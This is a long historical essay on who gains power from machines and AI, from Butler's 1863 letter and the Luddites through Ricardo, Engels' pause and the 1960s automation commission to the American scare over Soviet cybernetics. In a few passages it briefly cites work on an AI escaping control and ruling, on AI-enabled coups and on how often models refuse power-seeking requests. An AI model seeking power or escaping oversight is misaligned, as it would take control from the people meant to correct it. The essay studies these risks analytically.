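# Who gains power from AI: workers, companies, governments and rival nations in the history of fears about machines

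## Two questions about powerful machines: what they can do and who they serve

Fear of capable machines is about as old as industrial machinery, and it has taken two main forms. Some people have feared that machines would outgrow human control or displace people altogether. Others have feared that machines would give employers more power over workers, one company more power over its competitors, a government more power over its citizens, or one country more power over another. The first fear raises the capability question, which is what a machine will be able to do and whether people can keep it under control. The second raises the distributional question, which is who gains or loses power because the machine exists, whether people, companies or states. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, has revived both questions, and public debate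 often confuses them.

### Butler and Wiener

On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter now known as *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, an English author then living in the colony, had signed it "Cellarius". He applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, with the lever and the pulley among the lowest forms of life, the engines of the steamship Great Eastern among the highest, and usefulness to man in place of natural selection. People were giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, and Butler thought these abilities would one day serve machines as intellect had served mankind. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People would live as horses and dogs live among us, treated kindly on the whole because machines would still need people to build and repair them. He ended by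 calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

Much of the letter is comic (Butler regrets that the courtship of steam engines still seems remote), but it also makes a definite argument, which treats mankind as a single party and leaves out the owners of machines. Butler remarks that more and more men spend their lives as "slaves" tending machines, and he counts this as a gain for the machines, although it was mill owners who set the terms on which mill hands worked in 1863.

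Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, revived the question of who owns the machines. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated November 1947, he wrote that automatic control had turned Butler's fantasy into an immediate problem, and he expected it to cheapen routine human labour. He ended by worrying that he and his colleagues were contributing to "the concentration of power", because he thought power always ends up with the most unscrupulous people.

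He made the point more exactly in reply to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed the book in *Le Monde*. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and public opinion and work out the most probable course of events. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every human "game", and could offer all the others a choice between ruin and planned co-operation. Wiener (1950) answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, revised in 1954, that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. He feared instead that machines "helpless by themselves" would let one person, or a bloc of people, tighten their control over everyone else. Wiener thought he was underlining Butler's warning, as restated in the novel *Erewhon*, but he had reversed it, because Butler's machines conquer mankind by using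 men as their instruments.

Wiener also considered what machines could do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he reported that after 10 to 20 hours of practice, draughts-playing programs could beat the people who had programmed them. A machine that works faster than its operators can follow may do damage before they know they should switch it off. In one of his examples, a bottle factory instructed to maximise output bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than can be sold.

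A machine can work exactly as its owner wants and still harm other people. In Wiener's story, the factory machine fails its owner. If it had stopped exactly when the owner wished, nobody would have complained about control, but the owner's competitors might still have lost their trade and their workers their wages. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point on a far larger scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where some routes to catastrophe start from human misuse of "a system working exactly as intended".

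Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that a state which reached superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before its rivals might come to rule over them, but that an AI which escaped control might rule instead. Remedies for these risks can also conflict. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to race far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could also serve a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner was mainly addressing what the machines can do, while Rendall and colleagues were addressing who they serve, so each side could be right.

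### Power and its concentration

Power is the ability to get what one wants when others object. This definition follows the sociologist Max Weber. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, also follows him, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Resistance matters to the definition because people can get more of what they want without gaining power over anyone else. A farmer with a better plough gets more of what she wants, but she has no more say over her neighbours until the plough lets her buy their land.

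*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) defines power more loosely, as a capacity to obtain the outcomes one wants, but distinguishes gaining power without taking it from anyone, removing another party's power, and taking that power for oneself. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests for help with such aims and put them to 24 AI models, half American and half Chinese. On average the models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user gained and nobody lost, 14.5 percent of those in which another party lost and the user gained nothing, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user took power from somebody else. The last figure rose to 41 percent when the loser was a whole society. Each request was a single message that named no method, so the results are evidence of how models react to a stated aim, but only weak evidence of what they would do over weeks of work. Martorell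 and colleagues also note that research on AI and power has mostly concerned power that AI systems might seek for themselves. Work on people who use AI to seek power remains largely theoretical.

Concentration of power is a shift that leaves fewer people able to decide important matters, and others less able to check them. It differs from inequality of wealth, although each can increase the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, groups the two under "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Stead and Hobbs call the risk extreme only if AI brings power to a few, the few use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The world is some distance from that. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice organisation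 80,000 Hours, notes that the three richest men hold around $1 trillion between them, but also that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output.

### AI at the end of 2026

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. The strongest work as agents: a person gives them a goal, and they plan, write and run code, use other software and check the result. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. They also do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which Rendall and colleagues regard as arguably the early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle in AI research. Methods for making these systems do what their makers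 intend remain imperfect.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running one takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers keep many frontier models on their own machines and sell access, so they can raise the price, refuse a customer or withdraw the product. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The developer can then no longer refuse users, though those without compute gain little directly.

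### Four routes by which machines shift power

Machines can replace workers, which lowers wages or slows their growth and shrinks the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Workers also lose bargaining strength, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer who can do without them. This outcome is not automatic. In *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, an interview with Viswanath, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson blame the stagnant incomes of early industrial Britain partly on machines that displaced labour and partly on politics, since trade unions were illegal and the country was far from democratic. They credit the wider gains in the United States after 1945 to new tasks, training and strong unions.

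Rulers also depend on soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or back a challenger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this dependence would end if AI that obeyed a dictator could perform the key functions of the state. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. The same reasoning applies to any large undertaking. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours remarks that anyone who needs that many people must persuade them that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

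A machine can also put one company or country ahead of its rivals. The lead could build up through small advantages or, as Stead and Hobbs suggest, come suddenly if AI begins to improve AI inside a single laboratory. It is uncertain whether such a lead would last. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that techniques spread fast but weaker evidence about power, because a country may match another's test scores and still have far fewer chips to run its models on.

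A firm or state that controls an input everybody needs and few can supply has power over everyone who builds machines, even if it builds none itself. For AI, that input is compute. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of AI compute.

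These routes can reinforce one another, as when a company's lead brings in the money to buy up scarce chips. 80,000 Hours lists several forces that push the opposite way. Competition may keep good models cheap and widely available, more companies may reach the frontier, and those behind may catch up if AI does not rapidly accelerate AI research.

### The race argument and threat inflation

One of the most common arguments in AI politics is the race argument, which holds that a country must not slow or restrict its AI because a rival would then take the lead. Senator Ted Cruz made this argument in 2025, when he said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri finds a comparable argument in Beijing, though he has to infer motives there from public statements and successive drafts of rules.

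Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the argument: that a lead won by speed will last, that regulation slows developers down appreciably, and that the security of being ahead outweighs the danger of less careful AI. He rejects all three. His case against the second is the weakest, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. The assumptions also hold better for some measures than for others. For example, a ban on training large models would delay a country far more than a requirement to report accidents would.

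Even when the race argument is sound, it is only about which country will be stronger and leaves open who within that country will gain power. Companies that a rule would have restricted benefit from its absence whether or not the nation does.

Threat inflation means presenting a rival's ability or intention as greater than the evidence supports. The Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who describe it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) distinguishes deliberate exaggeration meant to persuade from honest misjudgement and from fear that spreads without elites promoting it. These are hard to tell apart because outsiders can seldom show what a speaker privately believed, even though they can often show that a claim went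 beyond the evidence.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who say that the idea of an AI race with China began as a fiction and that many of its prominent promoters stand to profit from it. Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters probably believe in the race, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

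The rival may still be real. Although the Carnegie paper questions the politics of fear, it calls China an immense challenge to American security and prosperity, and a company that profits from a warning may still be right. A false alarm can also come true later. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold, so evidence about a rival can go out of date within a few years.

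### Five questions for nine cases

The nine cases that follow run from machine-breaking in early industrial England to the American argument of 2026 over slowing AI development. The same five questions apply to each:

1. Whom did people expect to gain from the machine?
2. What did anyone know at the time about what it could do?
3. What did people do out of fear?
4. Who gained from that response?
5. How did the prediction turn out?

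The fourth question needs separate treatment because people can benefit from fear of a machine even when the machine does less than expected. A laboratory may win a grant, a ministry may get a larger budget, or a company may get relief from a rule. Benefiting from a fear does not prove that someone invented it. The fifth question can be answered only partly, at best, for the most recent cases.

The nine cases are a small sample, mostly American, and were chosen because they are well documented. This favours fears that reached a legislature, a court or the front page. Fears that came to nothing, or that officials kept secret, are mostly missing, so the cases can show how a fear of machines moves power from one group to another, but not how often this happens.

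## Workers and owners: from machine-breaking to the automation debate

In March 1811 framework knitters near Nottingham, who made stockings on hand-worked machines, began breaking the machines of certain employers. The attacks spread to the woollen districts of Yorkshire and the cotton towns of Lancashire, and recurred until 1816. The attackers signed their threatening letters with the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed, and became known as Luddites. Most of them had a narrower complaint than the general dislike of technology that the word now implies.

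The knitters objected to how some hosiers, the merchants who rented out stocking frames and bought the stockings, were using the frames. They did not object to the frame itself, which was more than two hundred years old and gave them their living. These hosiers cut piece rates, paid in goods instead of money, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and flooded the market with shoddy stockings sewn from wide pieces of cloth. Knitters often smashed these hosiers' frames and left a neighbour's alone. In Yorkshire, workers did object to newer machinery. Croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that did the same job with far fewer workers. The machine-breakers knew what the machines could do, since they had often worked beside them, and they expected employers to gain at their expense.

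Workers had few lawful ways to resist. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned trade unions, and in 1809 Parliament repealed old laws that restricted machinery in the woollen trade. An 1812 bill to regulate hosiery passed the Commons but failed in the Lords. That year Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, over the objections of Lord Byron, and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. The authorities at York hanged seventeen men in January 1813. Some Nottingham hosiers raised their rates for a time, but the state's response mainly strengthened employers, who could now install machines under military protection.

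### Ricardo's machine

The historian of economics Andrea Maneschi notes that machine-breaking also made machinery a lively subject among economists. David Ricardo, the leading economist in Britain, changed his mind about machines in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the 1821 third edition of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had believed that labour-saving machines benefited everybody, because a manufacturer who discharged workers would still have the capital that had employed them and would use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo now thought this was wrong, and gave an example to show why.

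An owner has £20,000 of capital. Buildings and tools make up £7,000 of it, and the other £13,000 is a stock of food and necessaries that supports his workers for a year. During the year they produce £15,000 of new necessaries. He keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages and takes £2,000 as profit, a return of 10 percent. One year he has half his workers build a machine. He pays everyone as usual, but at the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. After he takes his usual profit, his capital is still £20,000, but £7,500 of it is now the machine and only £5,500 is left for wages.

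| | Before | While the workers build the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

From then on the machine and the remaining workers produce £7,500 a year, just enough to replace the wage fund and pay the same profit. The owner is no worse off, and if the machine makes goods cheaper his £2,000 buys more. But the wage fund has shrunk by 58 percent, mostly because the yearly product has halved. Labour's share of that product has also fallen, from 87 to 73 percent. Ricardo thought he had been wrong to assume that whatever raised owners' income must also raise total output, on which workers depend. He concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

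Workers can lose even when output rises. Ricardo imagined a farmer who could earn more by feeding horses with the food that supports fifty of his men. The farm may then produce more, but the men will lose their jobs unless the gain is large enough for him to employ them as well as the horses.

Ricardo did not want to stop machinery. His example assumed a sudden invention, but he thought that in practice owners introduced machines gradually and paid for them mostly from new savings. Cheaper goods would let them save more, and in time those savings might employ as many people as before. He warned that if Britain discouraged machines, capital would go abroad, where it would employ no British workers, and foreign manufacturers would undersell British ones. This is an early form of the race argument, and it offers no remedy for workers displaced by machines.

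### Engels' pause

Historians still dispute whether British workers as a class lost ground in this way. In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that Engels was broadly right about how the gains were distributed. By Allen's estimates, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, meaning what wages could buy, rose by only 12 percent and the rate of profit roughly doubled. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

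Allen explains both periods by the demand for capital. New techniques needed more machines and buildings, which raised profits. Owners saved and invested part of those profits. Around the middle of the century, there was enough capital to go with the new techniques, and wages rose along with output. On this account, the inequality funded the later growth, although many workers died before wages rose.

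Another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts (2020), makes the main challenge in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He recalculates the rise in output per worker as 39 percent and disputes Allen's account of the labour share. The disagreement is about which prices to use when adjusting wages. A cotton worker's standard of living depends on the price of bread and rent, but the fraction of a mill's revenue that goes to wages depends on the price of cotton cloth. Cloth was becoming much cheaper, so wages could lag behind the cost of living and still keep up with the value of what workers produced. Crafts estimates that from 1770 to 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9 percent, while wages rose by 27.1 percent when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought and by 39.8 percent when adjusted for the prices of what the economy produced. Both historians put labour's share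 of national income at 55.8 percent in 1800, but for 1840 Allen has 49 percent and Crafts 59.2 percent.

Allen had tried to meet the point about prices by repeating the calculation in current money, and still found a fall, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. Crafts has the better data, however, with annual estimates of output and prices that did not exist in 2009. Allen's own later work, based on contemporary tables of incomes by social class, also gives labour the same share in 1846 as in 1798. Profits did take a much larger part of national income, but in Crafts's figures they took it from landlords, whose share fell from 21.8 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. (A third historian, Gregory Clark, thinks that real wages grew faster than output per head and that workers were the winners. Allen and Crafts both doubt his wage figures.)

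There is good evidence that living standards lagged for a long time, but the evidence for a large shift of income from workers to owners is weak. Crafts adds that the economy as a whole was not changing very fast. Steam power contributed almost nothing to productivity before 1830, so the period is a poor model for a technology that transforms everything at once.

Averages also don't show the people whom machines ruined. Handloom weavers did well at first, because mechanical spinning gave them cheap yarn, and their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom arrived, and their weekly pay fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers remained.

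### From Wiener's letter to the 1966 commission

Norbert Wiener expected computers to do to routine mental work what engines had done to manual work. He wrote in *Cybernetics* that no wage is low enough for a labourer with a pick and shovel to compete with a steam shovel. He thought that once machines could also make simple decisions, a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy", though a few scientists and administrators would keep their value. He was willing to let machines take over drudgery but objected to a society that judged machines only by the money they saved.

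Wiener took his warning to the unions on 13 August 1949, in a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (now available as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). A leading corporation had asked him for advice on automatic control, and he had refused to help. But he had a clear idea of the design, in which a small, cheap, fast computer would read instruments, move the machinery, and check the results through sensors. It would lead to a car assembly line without employees, and he warned that the unemployment "can only be disastrous" if existing industrial firms controlled the technology. He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace drafted workers.

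Wiener offered to support either of two policies. The union could help to produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or it could try to suppress the idea. He doubted suppression would work, because other engineers would soon have the same idea. The first policy addressed who would gain from the machines, because it would have changed who owned them. The Walter P. Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between the two men up to 1952, but no joint plan came of it.

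By the early 1960s the fear had spread beyond Wiener. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), warned that machines were now taking over the sorting, filing and checking done by office workers. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the Detroit car worker James Boggs, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that the economy could soon produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour, but that most people could buy goods only if they had a job. It therefore proposed an adequate income for every family "as a matter of right", along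 with public works, more teachers and government licensing to control the speed of automation.

The committee's evidence was real but recent. Hourly productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, faster than usual, and unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. The committee counted 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, of which private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts. It also argued that official figures missed people who had given up looking for work, and put the true number without jobs at 8 million, about twice the official count. All this was consistent with a revolution in machinery, but also with an economy in which people and governments were spending too little.

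That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to find out which explanation was right. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), mostly supported the weak-spending explanation. The commission found that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", a phrase quoted in *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) on the economics blog Conversable Economist. If each worker produces 3 percent more per hour every year and the workforce grows by 1.9 percent, output has to grow by about 5 percent a year to keep everyone employed for the same hours. If people buy less than that, unemployment rises.

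The commission rejected most of the memorandum's diagnosis but shared some of its remedies, recommending an income floor for families and public jobs for people nobody else would hire. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that the commission's cure for unemployment worked by definition, since any lasting unemployment would show only that the government had not stimulated spending enough. Ben Seligman, a trade union researcher who had signed the memorandum, objected in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that the displaced, the young and the unskilled still had no new jobs, even though output had recently grown by as much as 6 percent a year.

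### What happened to jobs and wages

Events soon favoured the commission. In an introduction to its report, the chairman credited tax cuts and other fiscal measures with bringing unemployment down from 5.4 to about 4 percent, and by 1969 it was 3.5 percent. The Vietnam War makes this weaker evidence, since it was also drawing men into the army and raising government spending. But mass unemployment had not arrived when Wiener expected it. The share of American adults in paid work rose for most of the past 125 years, according to Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020), who led a task force on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

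Some of the people Wiener had worried about did lose their jobs. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a forum post that checks his forecast against later figures, quotes an estimate that the first wave of automation put more than a million factory workers out of work, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. The post calls his forecast naive. Several readers disagreed, because Wiener had been writing about machines that could replace an average person's judgement, which they thought nobody had yet built. Others noted that the share of American men who were working or looking for work had fallen from 87.5 percent in 1950 to about 70 percent. That fall is weak evidence about automation, because some of it happened as people stayed in school longer, the population aged and women took up paid work. But it does support the committee's 1964 complaint that the unemployment rate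 leaves people out.

Unemployment, the main fear in 1964, turned out to be a smaller problem than wages, which are harder to judge. The Heritage Foundation's *Automation and Technology Increase Living Standards*, which defends automation, calculates that American productivity per hour rose by 108 percent between 1973 and 2014, and average hourly compensation by 85 percent. It treats the two increases as nearly equal, but if both figures are adjusted with the same price index, labour's share of income fell by about a ninth. The average also includes executives' pay, so it may have risen much faster than the typical wage. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) describes recent decades as a time of stagnant typical wages and soaring profits, much like early industrial Britain.

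### A model of tasks

A simple model shows how people can keep their jobs while labour's share falls. Suppose that a country's output depends on many tasks, and that machines do a fraction *I* of them and people do the rest. Suppose also that every task has equal weight, in the sense that it receives the same portion of total spending however cheap or expensive it becomes. Owners of machines then receive the fraction *I* of national income, and workers receive the remainder:

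labour share = 1 − *I*

Take an economy with 100 tasks and an income of £1,000, in which machines do 40 of the tasks. *I* is 0.4 and workers earn £600. Owners now automate ten more tasks, so *I* rises to 0.5 and the labour share falls to 50 percent. Whether workers end up poorer depends on how much more the economy produces. If income rises to £1,300, they earn £650, more than before despite their smaller share. If the new machines are hardly better than the people they replaced and income rises only to £1,100, workers earn £550. Automation has to raise output by a fifth, to £1,200, for workers as a group to earn as much as before.

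The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo add that the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage pushes the other way. If 25 such tasks appear in this economy, machines do 50 out of 125, so *I* falls back to 0.4 and the labour share returns to 60 percent. Something similar happened in Britain. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families, many of them in new kinds of work, grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846, even while the power loom was destroying the weavers' trade.

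The equal weights are a strong assumption. If automated goods become very cheap and people spend the savings on nursing, teaching or meals out, human tasks gain weight and the labour share falls by less than the formula implies. The result also depends on people getting the new tasks. Boggs and Robert Theobald, two signatories of the 1964 memorandum, added a note of dissent saying that machines rather than people would fill new openings in conventional work. They were wrong about the following decades. But if AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, those tasks will no longer push the labour share back up, and workers may lose political influence as well as income.

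### Do gains reach workers by themselves?

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people decide how far new tasks make up for lost ones, and that those who already have power usually make the decision. In their interview with Viswanath, they reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology eventually raises everyone's wages. Johnson says this took 120 years in Britain, a delay they partly blame on the ban on unions. They also point to American unions after 1945, which accepted new machines but insisted that employers train workers to run them. Asking only for higher pay would have encouraged employers to automate faster. Acemoglu and Johnson do not want to block automation either, but they criticize what they call so-so automation, such as a chatbot that takes orders at a drive-through restaurant, which saves on staff without making anything much better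 or cheaper. In the task model, this is the case where income rises only to £1,100.

Crafts's figures are a problem for the British half of the argument. If labour's share hardly changed while unions were illegal and few workers could vote, bad institutions cannot have caused a large fall in it. They may still help explain why workers' living standards rose so slowly and why the weavers got so little help.

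A more general attack came in August 2026, when a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*. It is a reply to *Building pro-worker AI*, a report by three MIT economists that takes a similar view to Acemoglu and Johnson's and regards only technology that creates new tasks as clearly good for workers. ITIF objects that much of the rise in living standards has come from doing old tasks with less labour, as tractors did on farms. If a robot can install cable, electricians can do other work, and the country gets both the cable and that work. ITIF adds that many of the jobs at risk are dull or painful, and that a country that holds back such machines will lose investment and production to countries that do not, as Ricardo also warned.

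ITIF is right that the tractor would have failed a test based only on existing jobs, but this does less to answer the point about power. An electrician who finds other work may still have less bargaining strength than before, and the fact that a machine makes the country richer does not determine who gets the extra income. ITIF's remedy is more training. The post-war unions also demanded training, but they could threaten to strike if they did not get it.

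### AI and jobs in 2026

As ITIF summarises it, *Building pro-worker AI* holds that inequality has grown, wages have stagnated and labour's share of income has fallen, and that AI will speed up all three. The claim about AI is a forecast, but the trends are older than today's language models. When Crafts wrote in May 2020, economists had spent years trying to explain why labour's share was falling in rich countries, and several studies attributed a substantial part of the fall to technology, through the automation of routine tasks and cheaper equipment. ITIF replies that blaming automation for most of the fall is wrong or exaggerated. Either way, a low labour share in 2026 is not by itself evidence of AI's effect. A sudden break from the earlier trend would be better evidence, although trade, interest rates or the growing size of the largest companies could also cause one.

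Claims about lost jobs need the same care. A company that dismisses workers and says AI replaced them may be telling the truth, or it may be cutting costs after a bad year and giving the reason investors would most like to hear. A count of such announcements measures the job losses that employers attribute to AI. To show that AI caused the losses, researchers would need to compare similar companies or occupations that use it to different degrees, and find that employment diverged only after some of them adopted it. Announcements can also understate AI's effect, because they leave out companies that stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

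ITIF's most concrete evidence comes from the latest official survey of displaced workers available to it. About 66 percent of workers displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years were working again, as were 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those who had found full-time work earned at least as much as before. This is good evidence that people who lose a job, at least in mid-career, seldom stay out of work permanently. But the survey covers jobs lost for many reasons, so it cannot isolate the effect of AI, and it leaves out young people who never found a first job.

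## The American scare over Soviet cybernetics, 1961 to 1966

In the early 1960s, while American economists argued about what automation would do to jobs, some officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union would automate first. They thought Soviet planners might soon run an entire economy by computer and the United States had no way to respond. Their fear came from cybernetics, the science Norbert Wiener had founded, which by then had more followers in Moscow than in American universities.

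### Planning by feedback

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, and switches the heating on or off to close the difference. Wiener and his colleagues described animals, guided weapons and whole societies in the same way, although Wiener saw little self-correction in his own capitalist society.

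Soviet writers at first treated cybernetics as enemy propaganda. In 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov ridiculed American "thinking machines" in the *Literary Gazette*. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), he knew cybernetics only from one issue of *Time* magazine. Libraries then withdrew Wiener's book from general use, while military laboratories quietly built computers. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found a copy of the book in a secret library and decided that the critics were wrong. He and two senior mathematicians published a defence of cybernetics in 1955, two years after Stalin's death. In 1959 Kitov proposed a nationwide computer network for civilian use. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) suggests that this was the first such proposal anywhere.

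Reformers wanted the network because Soviet planning had poor feedback. Officials in Moscow set targets for factories across the country using reports that passed through many hands and that local managers had good reason to embellish. In the reformers' scheme, regional computer centres would collect figures from enterprises, work out a better plan, send instructions back and correct them as fresh figures arrived. Kitov wanted to join the centres into "a single automated system of control of the national economy". The idea also appealed to scientists tired of ideological disputes, who liked its neutral mathematical language, and Peters argues that officials saw a way to keep control of information without Stalin's violence.

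According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, a group of scientists published these proposals in October 1961 in the volume *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, just in time for the Communist Party's Twenty-Second Congress. The Congress adopted a new Party Program that named cybernetics among the sciences needed to build communism, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

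### From the CIA to the White House

In August 1961 the senior research staff of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the main history of the episode, describes how the CIA set up a special branch to study the threat. John J. Ford, a specialist on Russia, led the agency's task force on Soviet cybernetics, which warned that automation might make Soviet industry productive enough to disrupt world markets.

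On the evening of 15 October 1962, at the home of Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Ford told Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials that the growing Soviet commitment to cybernetics was a serious threat to Western society. The talk broke off when news arrived that the Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba.

Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen, because the CIA had taken no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He argued that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it. On 20 October, at the height of the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy in stronger terms. He wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have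 whole groups of industries under feedback control, run by "self-teaching computers", and that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

The Cuban missile crisis does not seem to have weakened the scare, although Peters thinks it may have. Schlesinger wrote his memo during the crisis and raised the matter with President Kennedy once it was over. On 28 November Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare American work with Soviet work and say what the difference meant for the future.

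### The experts' verdict

Wiesner was a good choice for the job. He had run the electrical engineering department at MIT and regarded Wiener as his mentor, so he had no prejudice against cybernetics. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired his panel. Its members included the psychologist George Miller, the mathematician John Tukey and the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. The panel met several times in 1963.

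Arrow had already given his opinion in a letter of 1 November 1962 to Walter Heller, the President's chief economic adviser. He wrote that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research that American corporations were already doing between them. Operations research uses mathematics to schedule production, manage stocks and solve similar problems. The Soviets were gathering huge quantities of economic data, but Arrow saw no sign that anyone knew how to use them. He thought that better information would do more for economic policy than computers, which might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". Arrow wrote the letter almost four weeks before the President asked for a review, although Baltic Worlds treats it as part of the panel's work. A leading economist's doubts had thus reached the White House within two weeks of Schlesinger's memo.

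Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, also took part in the panel's work. In his memoirs he recalled a thick CIA report about a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics, which he and his colleagues dismissed as "a fairy story". He joked that the panel had been too honest, because a finding of real danger would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years. Simon was writing almost thirty years later and the story makes him look good, but Arrow's letter and Wiesner's remark that the idea of a cybernetics gap was "ridiculous in the extreme" both support his account.

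In February 1963 the Hungarian émigré George Paloczi-Horvath sent Wiesner an alarmist manuscript predicting that Americans would soon worry about a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap". Wiesner disagreed with its thesis but sponsored further research and the publication of a revised version.

The panel stopped work without completing its study after President Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963 and Wiesner resigned. The CIA kept writing reports, and in February 1964 it sent about a hundred people across the government a secret report describing Soviet plans for a "Unified Information Net".

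### The CIA's study of Soviet AI

In July 1964 the CIA (1964) completed *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, a study of Soviet attempts to build machines that could recognise patterns, learn, solve problems and make decisions. It was more careful than Schlesinger's memo. It called AI a "far out" field that researchers had barely begun to explore, and said that nobody could yet evaluate its potential. It relied chiefly on openly published Soviet literature available by 1 May 1964.

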